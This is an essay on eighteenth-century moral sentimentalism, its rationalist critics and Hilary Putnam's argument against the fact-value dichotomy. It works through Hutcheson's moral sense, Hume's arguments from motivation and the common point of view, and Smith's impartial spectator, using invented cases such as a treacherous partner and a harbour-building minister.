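# The sentiment theory of moral judgement, its critics, and Putnam's argument against the fact-value dichotomy

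## What the dispute is about

Moral sentimentalism is the view that moral judgements come from, or consist in, feelings of approval and disapproval. Francis Hutcheson, David Hume and Adam Smith, three philosophers of the Scottish Enlightenment, developed it between 1725 and 1759. Their rationalist opponents held that reason or understanding alone discerns right and wrong. All three sentimentalists expected informed people with no stake in a case to feel the same way about it. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2002), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that Hume relied on this expectation to keep ethics respectable while denying that there are moral facts. Putnam also argued that the sharp separation of facts from values that grew out of Hume's work does not hold up.

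Suppose a merchant takes in a penniless boy, pays for his schooling and eventually makes him a partner. Once the partner knows the firm's secrets, he sells them to a rival and leaves the merchant bankrupt. Almost anyone who hears the story condemns him. The dispute is about what happens in the hearer who does so. The hearer may have detected a wrongness that belonged to the act before anyone heard of it, much as an auditor detects a false entry. Or the hearer may have understood the facts and then felt something, and the verdict "that was wrong" depends on that feeling.

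Eighteenth-century writers on both sides used cases of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson* quotes the rationalist Samuel Clarke, who held in 1706 that some ways of behaving fit the relations between people and others do not, as plainly as certain properties follow from the shape of a mathematical figure. John Balguy wrote in 1728 that a person indebted to a benefactor acts rightly when his conduct fits the relation of gratitude between them. On this account, the partner's treachery does not fit a real relation, and whoever condemns him has understood that it does not.

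Hutcheson, in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue*, started from how people react to ingratitude. Someone advised to act ungratefully toward a benefactor abhors the idea at first view. A large enough bribe may get him to do it, but not to approve of it. Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, called ingratitude the most horrid of crimes and traced its viciousness to the feeling of whoever contemplates it. Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, considered a man who merely fails to repay a benefactor in need. He thought that every impartial spectator disapproves of such a man, but that nobody may punish him, because he has done no positive harm. The partner in the story has done a great deal of harm, so Smith's spectator would also share the merchant's resentment and want the partner to suffer for it.

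The word "sentiment" at the time meant a feeling, and the sentiments that matter here are the approval or disapproval a person feels when considering a character or an action. Recent philosophers use the word more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), for example, also uses it for desires and plans.

Rationalists and sentimentalists disagree about whether people could reach a moral verdict by reason alone. A rationalist can accept that the story makes people angry, and say that they are angry because they see that the act was wrong. A sentimentalist can accept that reaching a moral judgement is mostly a matter of reasoning. Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, gave reason a considerable share in moral decisions, since only reasoning can establish the circumstances and show what such conduct tends to bring about. If the merchant turned out to have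 robbed his partner for years, most hearers would think again, and a sentimentalist can easily explain why.

### From Hutcheson to Putnam

Hutcheson's *Inquiry* (1725) built on the Earl of Shaftesbury's idea of a natural sense of right and wrong. Hutcheson called it the moral sense, meaning a disposition to feel approval or dislike of actions before any thought of one's own gain or loss. He first argued against Thomas Hobbes and Bernard Mandeville, who traced morality to self-interest, and in 1728 he argued at length against the rationalists.

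Hume published his *Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739 and 1740 and restated its moral theory in the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* in 1751. He explained the moral sense by sympathy, the process through which one person comes to feel what another feels, and did not think it had to be a basic human faculty. Because people sympathise more readily with friends than with strangers, he added a correction, the common point of view, which is a shared standpoint from which people judge a person's character by its effects on those around that person, whoever they are. Smith's book followed in 1759, and he kept revising it until the sixth edition of 1790. In his version, a person sympathises by imagining himself in the other's place, and the standard of judgement is the reaction of an impartial spectator, an imagined observer who knows the facts and has nothing to gain or lose.

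Putnam says that many followers of Immanuel Kant, who wrote later in the century, read him as treating "murder is wrong" as a way of saying "do not murder". A command does not describe a fact, so on this reading Kant agrees with Hume that a moral judgement does not either. But unlike Hume, he thought that reason could justify the command.

The next large change came with logical positivism, a movement that grew up around the Vienna Circle in the 1920s and 1930s. The positivists sorted statements into those that are true or false by the rules of language alone, those that observation can test, and those that are nonsense as far as knowledge goes. They put ethics in the third group. Rudolf Carnap, a leading member, allowed that ethical sentences may stir up feelings and images, but pointed out that any arbitrary string of words can do that. Others in and around the movement held that moral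 sentences express feelings or are disguised commands.

This family of views is now called noncognitivism. Noncognitivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes or commands and do not state facts, while cognitivists hold that they are meant to state facts and express beliefs. The positivists' dismissive tone did not last. According to Mark van Roojen's *Expressivism* (2015), present-day expressivists have developed the earlier theory, most of them to vindicate everyday moral talk.

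Putnam came to the subject from the philosophy of science and language. In 1951 W. V. Quine had attacked the positivists' division between truths of language and truths of fact. Putnam argued that the division between facts and values fails in a similar way, in lectures at Northwestern University's law school in November 2000 that became the first part of his 2002 book. He also had a practical worry, because economists advise governments and their dominant view had long been Lionel Robbins's, that there is no room for argument when people disagree about values. Putnam contrasted this view with the work of Amartya Sen, an economist who argues about values, in particular about which goods matter for human welfare.

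### Four claims that need separating

Over these three centuries a cluster of ideas has travelled under Hume's name. It contains at least four claims:

1. Moral judgement comes from feeling. (Sentimentalism.)
2. Informed, impartial and psychologically normal people feel the same approval and disapproval in the same circumstances. (The convergence assumption.)
3. There are no moral facts: nothing makes it true that the partner did wrong.
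4. Every judgement is either factual or evaluative, and only factual judgements admit of objective truth or justification. (The fact-value dichotomy.)

People can easily slide from one claim in this dispute to the next, but none follows safely from the one before. If condemnation is a feeling, there seems to be nothing for it to be right about. People may then conclude that there are no moral facts, and from there that values as a whole are beyond argument. Those alarmed by this may reassure themselves that all decent people feel alike.

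Sentimentalism is several theses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal about a French handyman called J. A neighbour whom J. hardly knew let him spend a whole day installing a skylight, work worth more than 600 euros, and ate lunch in front of him without offering him any. A few days later the neighbour proposed that they take a scuba course together. J. hinted that he could not afford the 150 euros, and the neighbour went alone. We can ask what causes people to think badly of the neighbour, what that thought consists in, what (if anything) makes it true, and what would justify it. "Feeling" is a possible answer to each question, and a person can give that answer to one without giving it to the other three.

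A sentimentalist can believe in moral facts and hold that we detect them by feeling, much as a cook can tell from disgust at the smell that milk has gone off. Hutcheson may have thought of the moral sense in this way. In his posthumous *System of Moral Philosophy*, he wrote that we take pleasure in contemplating a virtuous person because the person is excellent, and that the pleasure does not make the person excellent. Other passages suggest otherwise, and the twentieth-century philosopher William Frankena read him as a noncognitivist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects Frankena's reading and leans towards the view that, for Hutcheson, feeling gives access to a quality that exists independently of it.

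Denying moral facts does not require sentimentalism either. Error theorists deny that there are any moral facts, yet they take moral statements to be ordinary assertions that are false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains, noncognitivists also deny moral facts but think that moral statements cannot be true or false. An error theorist would say that the hearer who condemns the partner has a mistaken belief, while a noncognitivist would say that he has made no mistake, since he has expressed an attitude and asserted nothing.

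The assumption that informed and impartial people feel alike can also be separated from the claim that moral judgement comes from feeling. Someone might trace all moral judgement to feeling and still expect feelings about treachery to vary as much as feelings about oysters. A rationalist could accept that informed and impartial people feel alike, and explain it by saying that they have all understood the same thing.

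It is harder to say what agreement would prove. Suppose every informed and impartial person does disapprove of the partner. If "wrong" simply means "such as to arouse disapproval in people of that sort", then it is a fact that he did wrong. Putnam insists that Hume never gave moral words this meaning, and cites Hume's statement that the crime of ingratitude is not any particular fact. But a few paragraphs later Hume wrote that his hypothesis "defines virtue" as whatever gives a spectator the pleasing sentiment of approbation, which looks much like the reading Putnam calls a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports heated debate about what Hume meant by each of his main theses, so it would be rash to conclude that he simply denied moral facts.

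The dichotomy is the broadest of the four because it covers every judgement, in physics and economics as much as in morals. Carnap accepted both the dichotomy and the denial of moral facts. He did not need the convergence assumption, because if ethical sentences are nonsense, it hardly matters who would agree with them. One could also deny that there are facts about right and wrong and still doubt that all of language divides into two classes.

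Putnam rejects the fact-value dichotomy but keeps a modest distinction. He says that ethical judgements differ from others, just as chemical judgements do, and that nothing metaphysical follows from either difference. He thinks that ethical judgements can be objective, although he refuses to posit a special realm of ethical properties for them to describe. He uses "entanglement" for the way description and evaluation depend on each other. *A split path to a single unified truth*, a review in Times Higher Education, summarizes his view that claims about values typically come mixed with descriptive ones, and that words like "correct" and "unwarranted" apply to them too. None of this rules out a role for feeling in moral judgement, so a sentimentalist could in principle agree with him.

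### What would count as evidence

Eighteenth-century sentimentalists relied mainly on introspection. Hutcheson told his readers to examine their own feelings, and Hume told his to look there for vice. Introspection is relevant evidence for sentimentalism, but a reader who finds anger at the partner cannot tell by introspection alone whether the anger produced the verdict or the verdict produced the anger. Psychologists can do better by altering the feeling and seeing whether the verdict changes. Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show whether the verdict was true.

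Introspection is nearly useless for testing the convergence assumption, because it gives each person evidence only about themselves. Testing the assumption requires comparing many people across many societies. The assumption also includes three conditions that let a defender dismiss any dissenter as misinformed, partial or abnormal. Unless researchers define those terms before surveying people, no result could count against the assumption.

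Whether there are moral facts is mostly a matter for conceptual and logical argument, and the answer depends heavily on what one counts as a fact. The fact-value dichotomy is also open to conceptual argument, but because it claims to cover every judgement, one class of exceptions that cannot be explained away would refute it. The use of words and the practice of science therefore both matter to the dispute. A term such as "cruel", which philosophers call a thick concept, seems to describe and evaluate at once, whereas "wrong" is thin and mainly evaluates. Scientists choose between theories partly by standards such as simplicity and coherence, which Putnam calls epistemic values.

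Attempts to formalise moral judgement provide another kind of evidence. To formalise it is to replace it with an explicit procedure, such as a formula, a finite set of rules or any other computable method. Hutcheson made an early attempt in the *Inquiry*, with an equation in which the public good a person produces equals his benevolence multiplied by his ability. He removed the symbols from the fourth edition. Anyone who now wants to build moral judgement into a machine faces the same task on a larger scale, and what kind of task it is depends on two of the disputed claims.

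If the convergence assumption is true, the builder can collect verdicts from many people, correct for ignorance and self-interest, and expect the corrected verdicts to converge. If it is false, some disagreements will remain after every correction. For example, two equally informed and impartial groups may differ over how much a grown man owes the person who paid for his schooling. The builder must then decide whose feelings the machine should follow, which is a moral judgement he cannot settle by polling more people.

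The dichotomy affects how he can divide the work. If facts and values can be cleanly separated, one component can establish what happened and another can apply values that somebody has supplied. Otherwise, the first component cannot describe what happened in neutral terms. It has to report either that the partner "betrayed" the merchant or that he "left for a competitor", and describe the merchant either as a benefactor or as an employer who got good value from a clever boy. Choosing between those descriptions already requires some of the judgement that the second component was meant to provide.

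Sentimentalism raises a separate doubt about whether the builder's machine would have moral competence, which is the ability to reach appropriate verdicts because of the considerations that bear on them. A machine might achieve moral performance by returning an appropriate verdict on the partner, on J.'s neighbour and on every other case put to it. But someone who thinks that moral judgement consists in feeling will say that a machine that feels nothing cannot have moral competence. Clarke's theory gives no such reason for doubt, since he holds that any rational being can understand the fitness of an action.

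## The case for feeling as the source of moral judgement

Hutcheson and Hume both argued that nobody could tell right from wrong without feeling. Hutcheson wrote the *Inquiry* mainly against people who thought that we approve of whatever benefits us, while Hume argued against the rationalists. The difference matters because a rationalist can accept nearly everything Hutcheson said about self-interest and still deny that approval is a feeling.

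### Hutcheson's moral sense

Hutcheson began by distinguishing two kinds of good. Houses, vineyards and good health are good for whoever has them, and other people often envy him for them. Honesty and generosity make other people love him, even if they expect nothing from him. If approval were only a sense of advantage, Hutcheson thought, we would feel much the same towards a fertile field as towards a generous friend, and a good person in a distant country would matter to us no more than the mountains of Peru. His argument runs:

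1. If people approved only of what benefits them, they would not approve of virtuous people who can do nothing for them.
2. They do approve of such people, in remote countries, in past ages and even in fiction.
3. So people do not approve only of what benefits them.

A defender of self-interest can reply that we imagine living among the people we read about, and respond to the benefit we would have had. Hutcheson answered that we would then always side with the winners and admire a successful tyrant. In Jonathan Bennett's modernised text of the book, *The origin of our ideas of virtue or moral good* (2011), which includes some later additions, Hutcheson also points out that we admire brave attempts that fail and harm everyone they were meant to help, even though they offer no benefit to imagine. A defender could also reply that virtue benefits mankind as a whole, and that a little of the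 benefit reaches each of us. In response, Hutcheson imagined a traveller who finds an old Greek treasure. The miser who hid it did far more for the traveller than any ancient hero did, so on this theory the traveller ought to think the miser exceptionally virtuous.

Hutcheson used the example of a bribe to argue that esteem is not an estimate of profit. A man offered money to esteem a stranger he knows to be cruel and treacherous may praise the stranger and behave like an admirer. But no sum will make him esteem the stranger, even though the payment makes the stranger profitable to him. Hutcheson compared the case to medicine, since a doctor's advice can get us to swallow a nauseous drink but cannot make us enjoy it. He added that people who change sides for money are often ashamed of it for the rest of their lives. If one of them does come to approve of what he did, Hutcheson thought, he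 does so by gradually adopting the moral principles of his new party, never by pointing to the money.

Esteem cannot be bought, which is a good argument against self-interest as the source of moral judgement. But it does not favour feeling over reason, because a bribe cannot change a belief any more than it can change a taste. No payment can make a person believe that seven is an even number, for example.

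The argument about a bet, which Hutcheson added in the third edition, concerns the motive for helping people. Some of his opponents said that we try to make others happy because seeing them happy gives us pleasure. Suppose that a gambler bets on whether a certain man, who always tells the truth about how he feels, will be happy next Tuesday. The gambler now has a motive to make him happy. Hutcheson reasoned roughly as follows:

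1. The gambler seeks another person's happiness as a means to his own pleasure, and nobody calls his efforts virtuous.
2. If kindness were a way of getting pleasure from other people's happiness, a kind person's motive would be of the same sort.
3. People do call kindness virtuous.
4. So kindness is not a way of getting that pleasure.

A cynic could object that we praise kind people only because we misunderstand their motives. Hutcheson offered two further cases in reply. In one, your friend is in great distress, and God offers either to relieve him or to erase your memory of him. If you only wanted to stop feeling bad, you would have no reason to prefer the first offer. In the other, God tells a good man that he is about to cease to exist, and lets him choose at the last instant whether his children will be happy or miserable. The man will feel nothing afterwards either way, but hardly anyone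 thinks he would be indifferent.

Hutcheson concluded from the cases about approval that people have a moral sense. He defined a sense as any disposition of the mind to receive an idea from the presence of an object, whether we want to or not. Many of his readers accepted John Locke's argument that no ideas are innate, and they suspected that a moral sense would bring innate ideas back. Hutcheson replied that only the disposition is inborn. A person can enjoy a regular shape without knowing any mathematics, and in the same way can approve of a generous act without having been born with the idea of generosity or any principle about it. He thought that education can teach us about advantages of an action that we had overlooked, but cannot give us an entirely new kind of idea, so approval could not have first come from education.

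Hutcheson defines "sense" so broadly that to say we have a moral sense is to say little more than that approval comes to us involuntarily and pleases us. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he also recognised senses of beauty, honour, dignity and other people's happiness, and his definition allows for many more. His account also risks circularity. If virtue is simply whatever pleases the moral sense, he cannot then identify the moral sense as the one that perceives virtue.

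Hutcheson answered the rationalists in 1728 by distinguishing two meanings of "a reason for an action". An exciting reason explains why someone acts. A lover of luxury pursues wealth because it buys pleasure, but this moves him only because he already wants pleasure. A justifying reason shows why an action deserves approval. The fact that a soldier's courage protects his countrymen justifies it only to people who already approve of protecting them. Hutcheson argued that truth alone cannot justify an action, because there are as many truths about cruel actions as about kind ones. Hume later made a similar point about motives. A man exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. Both philosophers assumed that a chain of reasons has to end in a feeling. Their opponents could reply that it ends in something we know by reason to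 be good.

### Hume's argument from motivation

Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, divided everything in the mind into impressions, which include sensations and feelings, and ideas, the fainter copies of them that we use in thinking. He then asked which of the two we use to tell virtue from vice. His best-known argument that we do not do it by comparing ideas has two premises:

1. Moral judgements influence what people do.
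2. Reason alone never influences what people do.
3. So reason alone does not produce moral judgements.

Hume supported the first premise by appealing to common experience. People hold back from actions they think unjust, and nobody would bother to teach morality if it had no effect on how people behave. He did not mean that moral judgements always override other motives.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* separates two arguments for the claim that reason alone never moves anyone. The first considers two kinds of reasoning. One kind works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, but a merchant who adds up her debts will act on the total only if she wants to pay them. The other draws conclusions from experience, but learning that a fruit is good for health moves only a person who wants to be healthy. The second argument is that reason discovers what is true or false,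 and only something that represents the world can be either. Anger at a friend's betrayal is a response to the betrayal, but like thirst, it does not represent anything. Hume concluded that feelings, decisions and actions can neither agree with reason nor conflict with it.

The argument from motivation is not valid as it stands. Flint and steel alone can produce a spark, and a spark can burn down a barn, but flint and steel cannot burn down a barn without hay. In the same way, reason alone might tell the partner that selling the merchant's secrets would be wrong, and this judgement might stop him, but only because he also wants to avoid doing wrong. To rule this out, Hume needs the stronger premise that moral judgements move people without any further passion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this premise controversial and finds no support for it in Hume. Anyone who says "I know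 it's wrong, but I don't care" seems to be a counterexample, unless we decide he does not really think it wrong.

The claim that reason alone never moves anyone also fits badly with the rest of Hume's philosophy. He held that only experience can show what causes what, so he could not rule out in advance that some belief causes an action. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* he wrote that beliefs about future pleasure and pain do produce desires. Some commentators avoid these problems by taking "reason" to mean the activity of comparing ideas. The argument then establishes only that comparing ideas is a different activity from telling virtue from vice. This conclusion is easier to defend, but weaker than the one Hume claimed.

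Hume also ran together two conclusions: that we do not discover right and wrong by reason alone, and that an action's wrongness does not consist in being contrary to reason. The first is about judgements and the second is about the property of being wrong. The argument from motivation bears only on the first, since it is judgements that motivate, and an act could be wrong without anyone having judged it so. Hume based the second conclusion on the claim that actions are neither true nor false. But a rationalist needs only the judgement about the action to be true. A bridge is neither true nor false, yet an engineer can discover by reasoning that it is unsafe.

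### The sapling, the murder and the ungrateful man

Hume's other arguments in the *Treatise* proceed by elimination. He thought the understanding can discover only relations and matters of fact, so if it alone discovered vice, vice would have to be one or the other.

Hume used the example of a tree to argue that wickedness does not consist in relations. An oak drops an acorn, and the sapling that grows from it eventually overtops and kills its parent. His premises are that the sapling stands in the same relations to the oak as a murderous child does to a parent, and that nobody thinks the sapling wicked. If wickedness consisted in those relations, the sapling would be wicked too. Hume expected the reply that a tree has no will. He answered that the will is only the cause of the killing, and that the relations are the same whatever causes them.

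That answer is weak, because a murderer usually knows whom he is killing and means to do it, while a sapling knows and intends nothing. Hume himself treated knowledge as important in the second *Enquiry*, where he contrasted Oedipus, who did not know that the man he killed was his father, with Nero, who knew that Agrippina was his mother. The sapling therefore refutes only a rationalist who describes the relation as just "offspring destroys parent". It does not refute Clarke, whose relations held between persons. But Hume also challenged the rationalists to name a relation that could hold only between a mind and things outside it, and to prove that this relation must influence every rational being. The second demand is much harder to meet than the example of the tree.

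The *Enquiry* has a better argument against the view that morality consists in relations. An ungrateful man returns ill-will for good-will, which is a relation of contrariety. Someone who returns good-will for ill-will stands in the same relation, yet we often praise him. A rationalist could reply that wrongness consists in an action's relation to the rule of right. Hume then asks how reason finds the rule. If it does so by examining the moral relations of actions, the explanation is circular.

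The argument about matters of fact is an invitation to search:

1. If the viciousness of a wilful murder were a fact about the murder, a careful examination of the murder would reveal it.
2. The examination reveals only passions, motives, decisions and thoughts.
3. So the viciousness is not a fact about the murder.

According to Hume, you find the vice in an act only when you look into your own breast and notice a feeling of disapproval. He compared virtue and vice to colours and sounds, which the science of his day placed in the mind and not in objects. In the *Enquiry* he looked for the crime in ingratitude. The only candidate is the ungrateful man's ill-will or indifference, but ill-will is not always a crime. It becomes one when he directs it at someone who has been good to him. Hume concluded that the crime is a combination of circumstances that arouses blame in a spectator.

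Searches of this kind can miss ordinary facts. An accountant who goes through a ruined merchant's books will find debts, receipts and an empty cash box, but no separate item that is the bankruptcy, even though he can prove that the merchant is bankrupt. Hume would reply that the accountant infers a new fact from the ones he has, as a geometer does with a triangle. He thought that when we judge an action, we must already have all the facts and relations before us, so there is nothing left to infer. Nero's critics know nothing about the murder that Nero did not know. This claim is central to Hume's case, but it is also where he comes closest to assuming what he set out to prove, because a rationalist will say that Nero failed to understand that what he was doing was wrong.

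### What reason still has to do

Hume began the second *Enquiry* (*An Enquiry into the Sources of Morals* in Bennett's modernised text) by admitting that both reason and feeling have a plausible claim to be the source of moral judgement. The case for reason is that people argue about justice and cite evidence, which they do not do about beauty. A defendant may first deny the act and then claim that it was lawful, and it would be odd if the court needed reason to judge the first plea and a different faculty to judge the second. The case for feeling is that morality moves us in a way that inference alone does not. Hume suspected that both cases were sound, and that reason and feeling work together in almost every moral judgement.

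Hume thought that we have to establish the facts by reasoning before we approve or condemn an act by feeling. If we do not know whether a dead man was the aggressor, we cannot yet say whether the person who killed him is a criminal, so Hume thought we should suspend both judgement and feeling until we find out. The reasoning can be difficult. A single just act may do harm, for instance, and be worth approving only because society benefits when everyone follows the rule, so we have to work out the effects of the whole practice. Hume argued that even someone who knew these effects would have no preference between useful and harmful conduct if they were completely indifferent to human happiness. He compared moral judgement to learning to appreciate the finer arts, where argument can correct a mistaken first impression but the final response is still a liking or a dislike.

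### Whether introspection can decide

People cannot easily tell by introspection whether a feeling caused a judgement or the judgement caused the feeling. Hume favoured a third view in the next section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*. He wrote that to feel pleased by a character in a particular way is already to feel that it is virtuous, so we do not infer its virtue from our pleasure.

The words "in a particular way" are essential. Wine and music both please us, but nobody calls wine harmonious, and the pleasure we take in a good character differs from both. It arises only when we set our own interests aside and take up the common point of view. A person with enough self-command can admit that his enemy has a fine singing voice and esteem the enemy's good qualities. But we cannot check by introspection that everyone has this special pleasure, or that it is present whenever they make a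 moral judgement.

Many moral judgements do not seem to involve any feeling. A magistrate reading her hundredth fraud case may conclude that the defendant acted badly and notice only mild boredom. Hume's explanation, in *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, was that the feeling is often "so soft and gentle" that we mistake it for an idea. He may have been right, but if we cannot distinguish some feelings from thoughts, failing to notice a feeling does not refute his theory, even though noticing one would confirm it.

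Changes of mind do not settle the matter either. If our anger fades when we learn that a killing was self-defence, Hume can say that the new fact changed our feeling, which then changed our judgement, while a rationalist can say that the judgement changed first and the feeling followed. Only an experiment could distinguish between the two accounts.

Hutcheson used introspection more modestly and more successfully. He wanted his readers to notice that they admired people without any thought of gain. They could be wrong about that too, but they did not have to work out which of two closely connected mental events caused the other.

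### What Hume thought a moral judgement means

Someone who hears about the partner's treachery says, "That was wrong." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four accounts of what Hume thought people do when they make such a remark, and reports significant support for each in his writings.

Antony Flew and Simon Blackburn are among those who read Hume as holding that someone who makes a moral judgement expresses a feeling and states no fact. This reading fits Hume's remark that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of" and his description of taste as "gilding or staining" objects with colours borrowed from feeling. It also easily explains why moral judgements motivate people, since feelings do. Readers sometimes support it with his paragraph on "is" and "ought", but the meaning of that paragraph is disputed.

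On another reading, the speaker reports a feeling. Hume wrote that when you call an action vicious, you mean only that, from the constitution of your nature, you have a feeling of blame when you contemplate it. Taken literally, this makes it hard to see how people can disagree. If the merchant's brother says the partner did wrong and the rival who bought the secrets says he did not, each may be reporting his own feelings correctly. This is less of a problem if they are reporting what a person would feel from the common point of view, because then one of them may be mistaken.

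In one of his proposals, J. L. Mackie suggested that the speaker ascribes to the action a power to cause disapproval in a suitable spectator. Hume's definition of virtue in the *Enquiry* and his comparison with colours both suggest this reading. But if wrongness is such a power, an observer with no moral feelings could apparently learn by experiment which actions have it, much as a chemist learns which powders make people sneeze. Reason would then discover something that Hume said it could not. His defenders can stress the word "alone". The belief that something causes a certain pleasure may depend on having felt that pleasure, in which case reasoning did not produce the belief by itself.

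The fourth account distinguishes a moral feeling, which is neither true nor false, from a moral belief, which can be either. Nicholas Capaldi takes the belief to be about people's moral feelings. Rachel Cohon compares it to a belief about colour or heat, which we form from what we have sensed. This account fits more of the text than the others, because it lets Hume say both that we feel morality and that we make mistakes about it. It also shows that he was far from proving that moral judgements cannot be true. As the encyclopedia points out, he did not think that all our beliefs come from reason, so he could deny that reason alone produces moral judgements without denying that they are beliefs.

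If moral judgements are about what a suitable spectator would feel, it matters whether all suitable spectators would feel the same. If two of them reacted differently to the partner, "That was wrong" would have no settled truth value until someone said which spectator counts.

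## How impartial spectators are supposed to agree

Hume's account of sympathy made disagreement of this sort look unavoidable, since people sympathise more with those close to them. Yet they approve equally of the same good qualities in China and in England, as Hume observed in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*. He put the resulting objection to himself:

1. If approval came from sympathy, it would vary as sympathy varies.
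2. Sympathy varies with distance, but approval does not.
3. So approval does not come from sympathy.

Hume first replied that every other theory faces the same difficulty. Whatever the source of our pleasure in people's virtues, we feel it less strongly for someone who lived in Greece two thousand years ago than for a close friend. This is a good reply to Hutcheson, who also traced approval to feeling, but a poor one to the rationalists, who would expect a judgement of reason to stay the same at any distance.

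His better reply was that a verdict can stay the same while the feeling behind it changes. A beautiful face gives less pleasure from twenty paces away, but we do not call it less beautiful, because we know how it would look up close. A master may feel more affection for a diligent servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he has only read about, but he does not rank the servant higher, because he knows that he would admire Brutus far more if he knew him equally well.

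### The common point of view

Hume thought that people correct their verdicts because they need to talk to one another. Everyone's position is different and keeps changing, so if we all praised and blamed from where we happened to stand, we would contradict each other constantly. We therefore look for a standpoint from which a character appears the same to everybody. My interests and yours will not provide one. But the interests of the person we are judging, and of the people who deal with him, are the same whoever considers them. The correction has five steps:

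1. Set aside your own interests and your ties to the person.
2. Fix on the people he has dealings with. Hume, in *Of goodness and benevolence*, called them a "narrow circle", and thought it right to look no further because human generosity seldom extends beyond family, friends and country.
3. Consider how a character like his usually affects those people. Luck does not count, so a generous man locked in a dungeon is still generous, although he can help nobody.
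4. Sympathise with them.
5. Praise or blame him accordingly, even if your own feelings have not caught up.

Hume needed the last step because he doubted that people can always change how they feel. He wrote that experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, "or at least" our language. A man who loses a fair contest may admit that the winner did nothing wrong and still hate him. Hume explained that when we blame an ancient crime as much as a recent one nearby, we know on reflection that the ancient crime would anger us as much if it were equally close. But to know what we would feel is to have a belief about a feeling. The more often verdicts and feelings differ, the harder it is to maintain that the verdict is the feeling.

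### Two spectators and a minister

In the second *Enquiry*, Hume applied the correction to statesmen. We feel more warmly towards one who serves our own country in our own time than towards one who helped a remote nation, but we may grant that they have equal merit. Hume gave no figures, but some invented ones show how the correction works.

Suppose an honest and hard-working minister rebuilds his country's harbours. His countrymen gain 10 units of welfare, while the country next door loses 6 because ships stop calling there. Clara, who lives in the minister's country, owns a warehouse by the docks and gains 4 herself. Pierre, a shipowner next door, loses 5. Each begins with a feeling that combines their personal gain or loss with the effect on each country, weighted by their sympathy for that country. The weight is 0.8 for their own country and 0.2 for the other.

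| Stage | Clara | Pierre |
|---|---|---|
| First feeling | 4 + 8 − 1.2 = 10.8 | −5 + 2 − 4.8 = −7.8 |
| After setting aside personal gain or loss | 8 − 1.2 = 6.8 | 2 − 4.8 = −2.8 |
| After counting only the minister's country | 8 | 2 |
| After correcting for distance | 8 | 8 |

At the last stage, Pierre asks how he would feel if he were as close to the minister's countrymen as Clara is, and multiplies 10 by 0.8. He may still dislike the minister intensely, but he and Clara now agree about his merit. They agree only because of five premises:

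- Each can tell how much of the original feeling came from self-interest. If Pierre's losses have led him to exaggerate the damage to his country, he may not notice.
- Both count the same people. If Pierre counts both countries equally, the total benefit is 4 and his verdict is 3.2. If his country had lost 15, his verdict would be −4.
- Both have the same information about the effects.
- Both weigh the effects in the same way. The gain of 10 might consist of 14 in trade minus 4 for fishing villages that the minister cleared. Someone who gave the villagers' loss double weight would make it 6.
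- Both would respond equally strongly from close up. A colder man, whose sympathy never rises above 0.3, would arrive at 3.

Hume defended his choice of whom to count in a note, where he wrote that we judge a statesman by what he does for his own country and disregard the harm he does to its rivals. He argued that we expect nothing else because everyone naturally prefers their own country, and that mankind does better when people serve their own communities than when they aim vaguely at the good of the species. But this last reason appeals to the interests of mankind, while he wanted the spectator to consider a narrower group. Someone who thinks a minister should not ruin neighbouring countries can appeal to the interests of mankind too. Whom to count therefore seems to be a moral question that the spectators have to answer before they can judge anyone.

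Hume also gave evidence against the premise about equal responses. He observed that a gentle man's idea of perfect virtue contains more kindness, while a bold man's contains more greatness of mind, because people respond most warmly to characters like their own. He said they do this "without reflection", which suggests that reflection could correct it. But he did not say what mixture of kindness and boldness the two men would agree on after reflecting.

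Some scholars doubt that Hume's spectators have to correct their moral feelings at all. Chamberlain, in *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the “Common Point of View”*, argues that, at least in the *Enquiry*, those feelings are uniform from the start. Once experience has taught us to associate a kind of character with happiness, thinking of any example of it produces the same calm approval, through a habit we cannot control. Hume illustrated such habits with a man hanging high above the ground in a strong iron cage, who cannot help imagining the fall even though he knows he is safe. On Chamberlain's reading, Clara and Pierre both feel the calm 8 from the beginning, mixed with more violent feelings such as gratitude and envy, and taking up the common point of view means voicing only the calm feeling.

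Chamberlain's reading fits the comparison between Brutus and the servant, where Hume wrote about affection rather than moral approval. It fits badly with Hume's statement in the *Treatise* that the sentiments behind approval must vary with distance, and Chamberlain concedes that several passages there seem to support the usual reading. If Chamberlain is right, agreement takes less effort, but it depends on everyone having learned to associate the same traits with happiness, which people who grew up in very different societies may not have done.

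### Smith's impartial spectator

Hume's spectator infers what other people feel from the causes or effects of their feelings, and catches the feeling as one taut string picks up the vibration of another. Smith thought the spectator's emotion comes from imagining the other person's situation. Hume's spectator therefore asks how a person's character affects the people around them, whereas Smith's puts himself in the person's place and asks whether he can share the motives they acted on.

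Suppose the minister rebuilt the harbours mainly because he hated the neighbouring country. Hume would have us consider how such hatred usually affects the people around a minister, and it might benefit his own countrymen a good deal. Smith would have us ask whether someone with no stake in the rivalry could share the hatred, and he probably could not. Smith's spectator can also share the resentment of the ruined shipowners, since no rule limits his sympathy to one country. The two procedures for reaching impartial agreement may therefore lead to different judgements of the same man.

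Hume was mainly explaining how people can agree about a third person, but Smith also used the spectator to explain how we judge ourselves. In his account, we examine our own conduct as we imagine a fair and impartial spectator would. This imagined judge, whom Smith also called conscience and "the man within", reminds us that we are only one of the multitude and no better than anyone else. If Clara were tempted to bribe the minister to build next to her warehouse, she would have to consider how the bribe looked to someone who did not own a warehouse.

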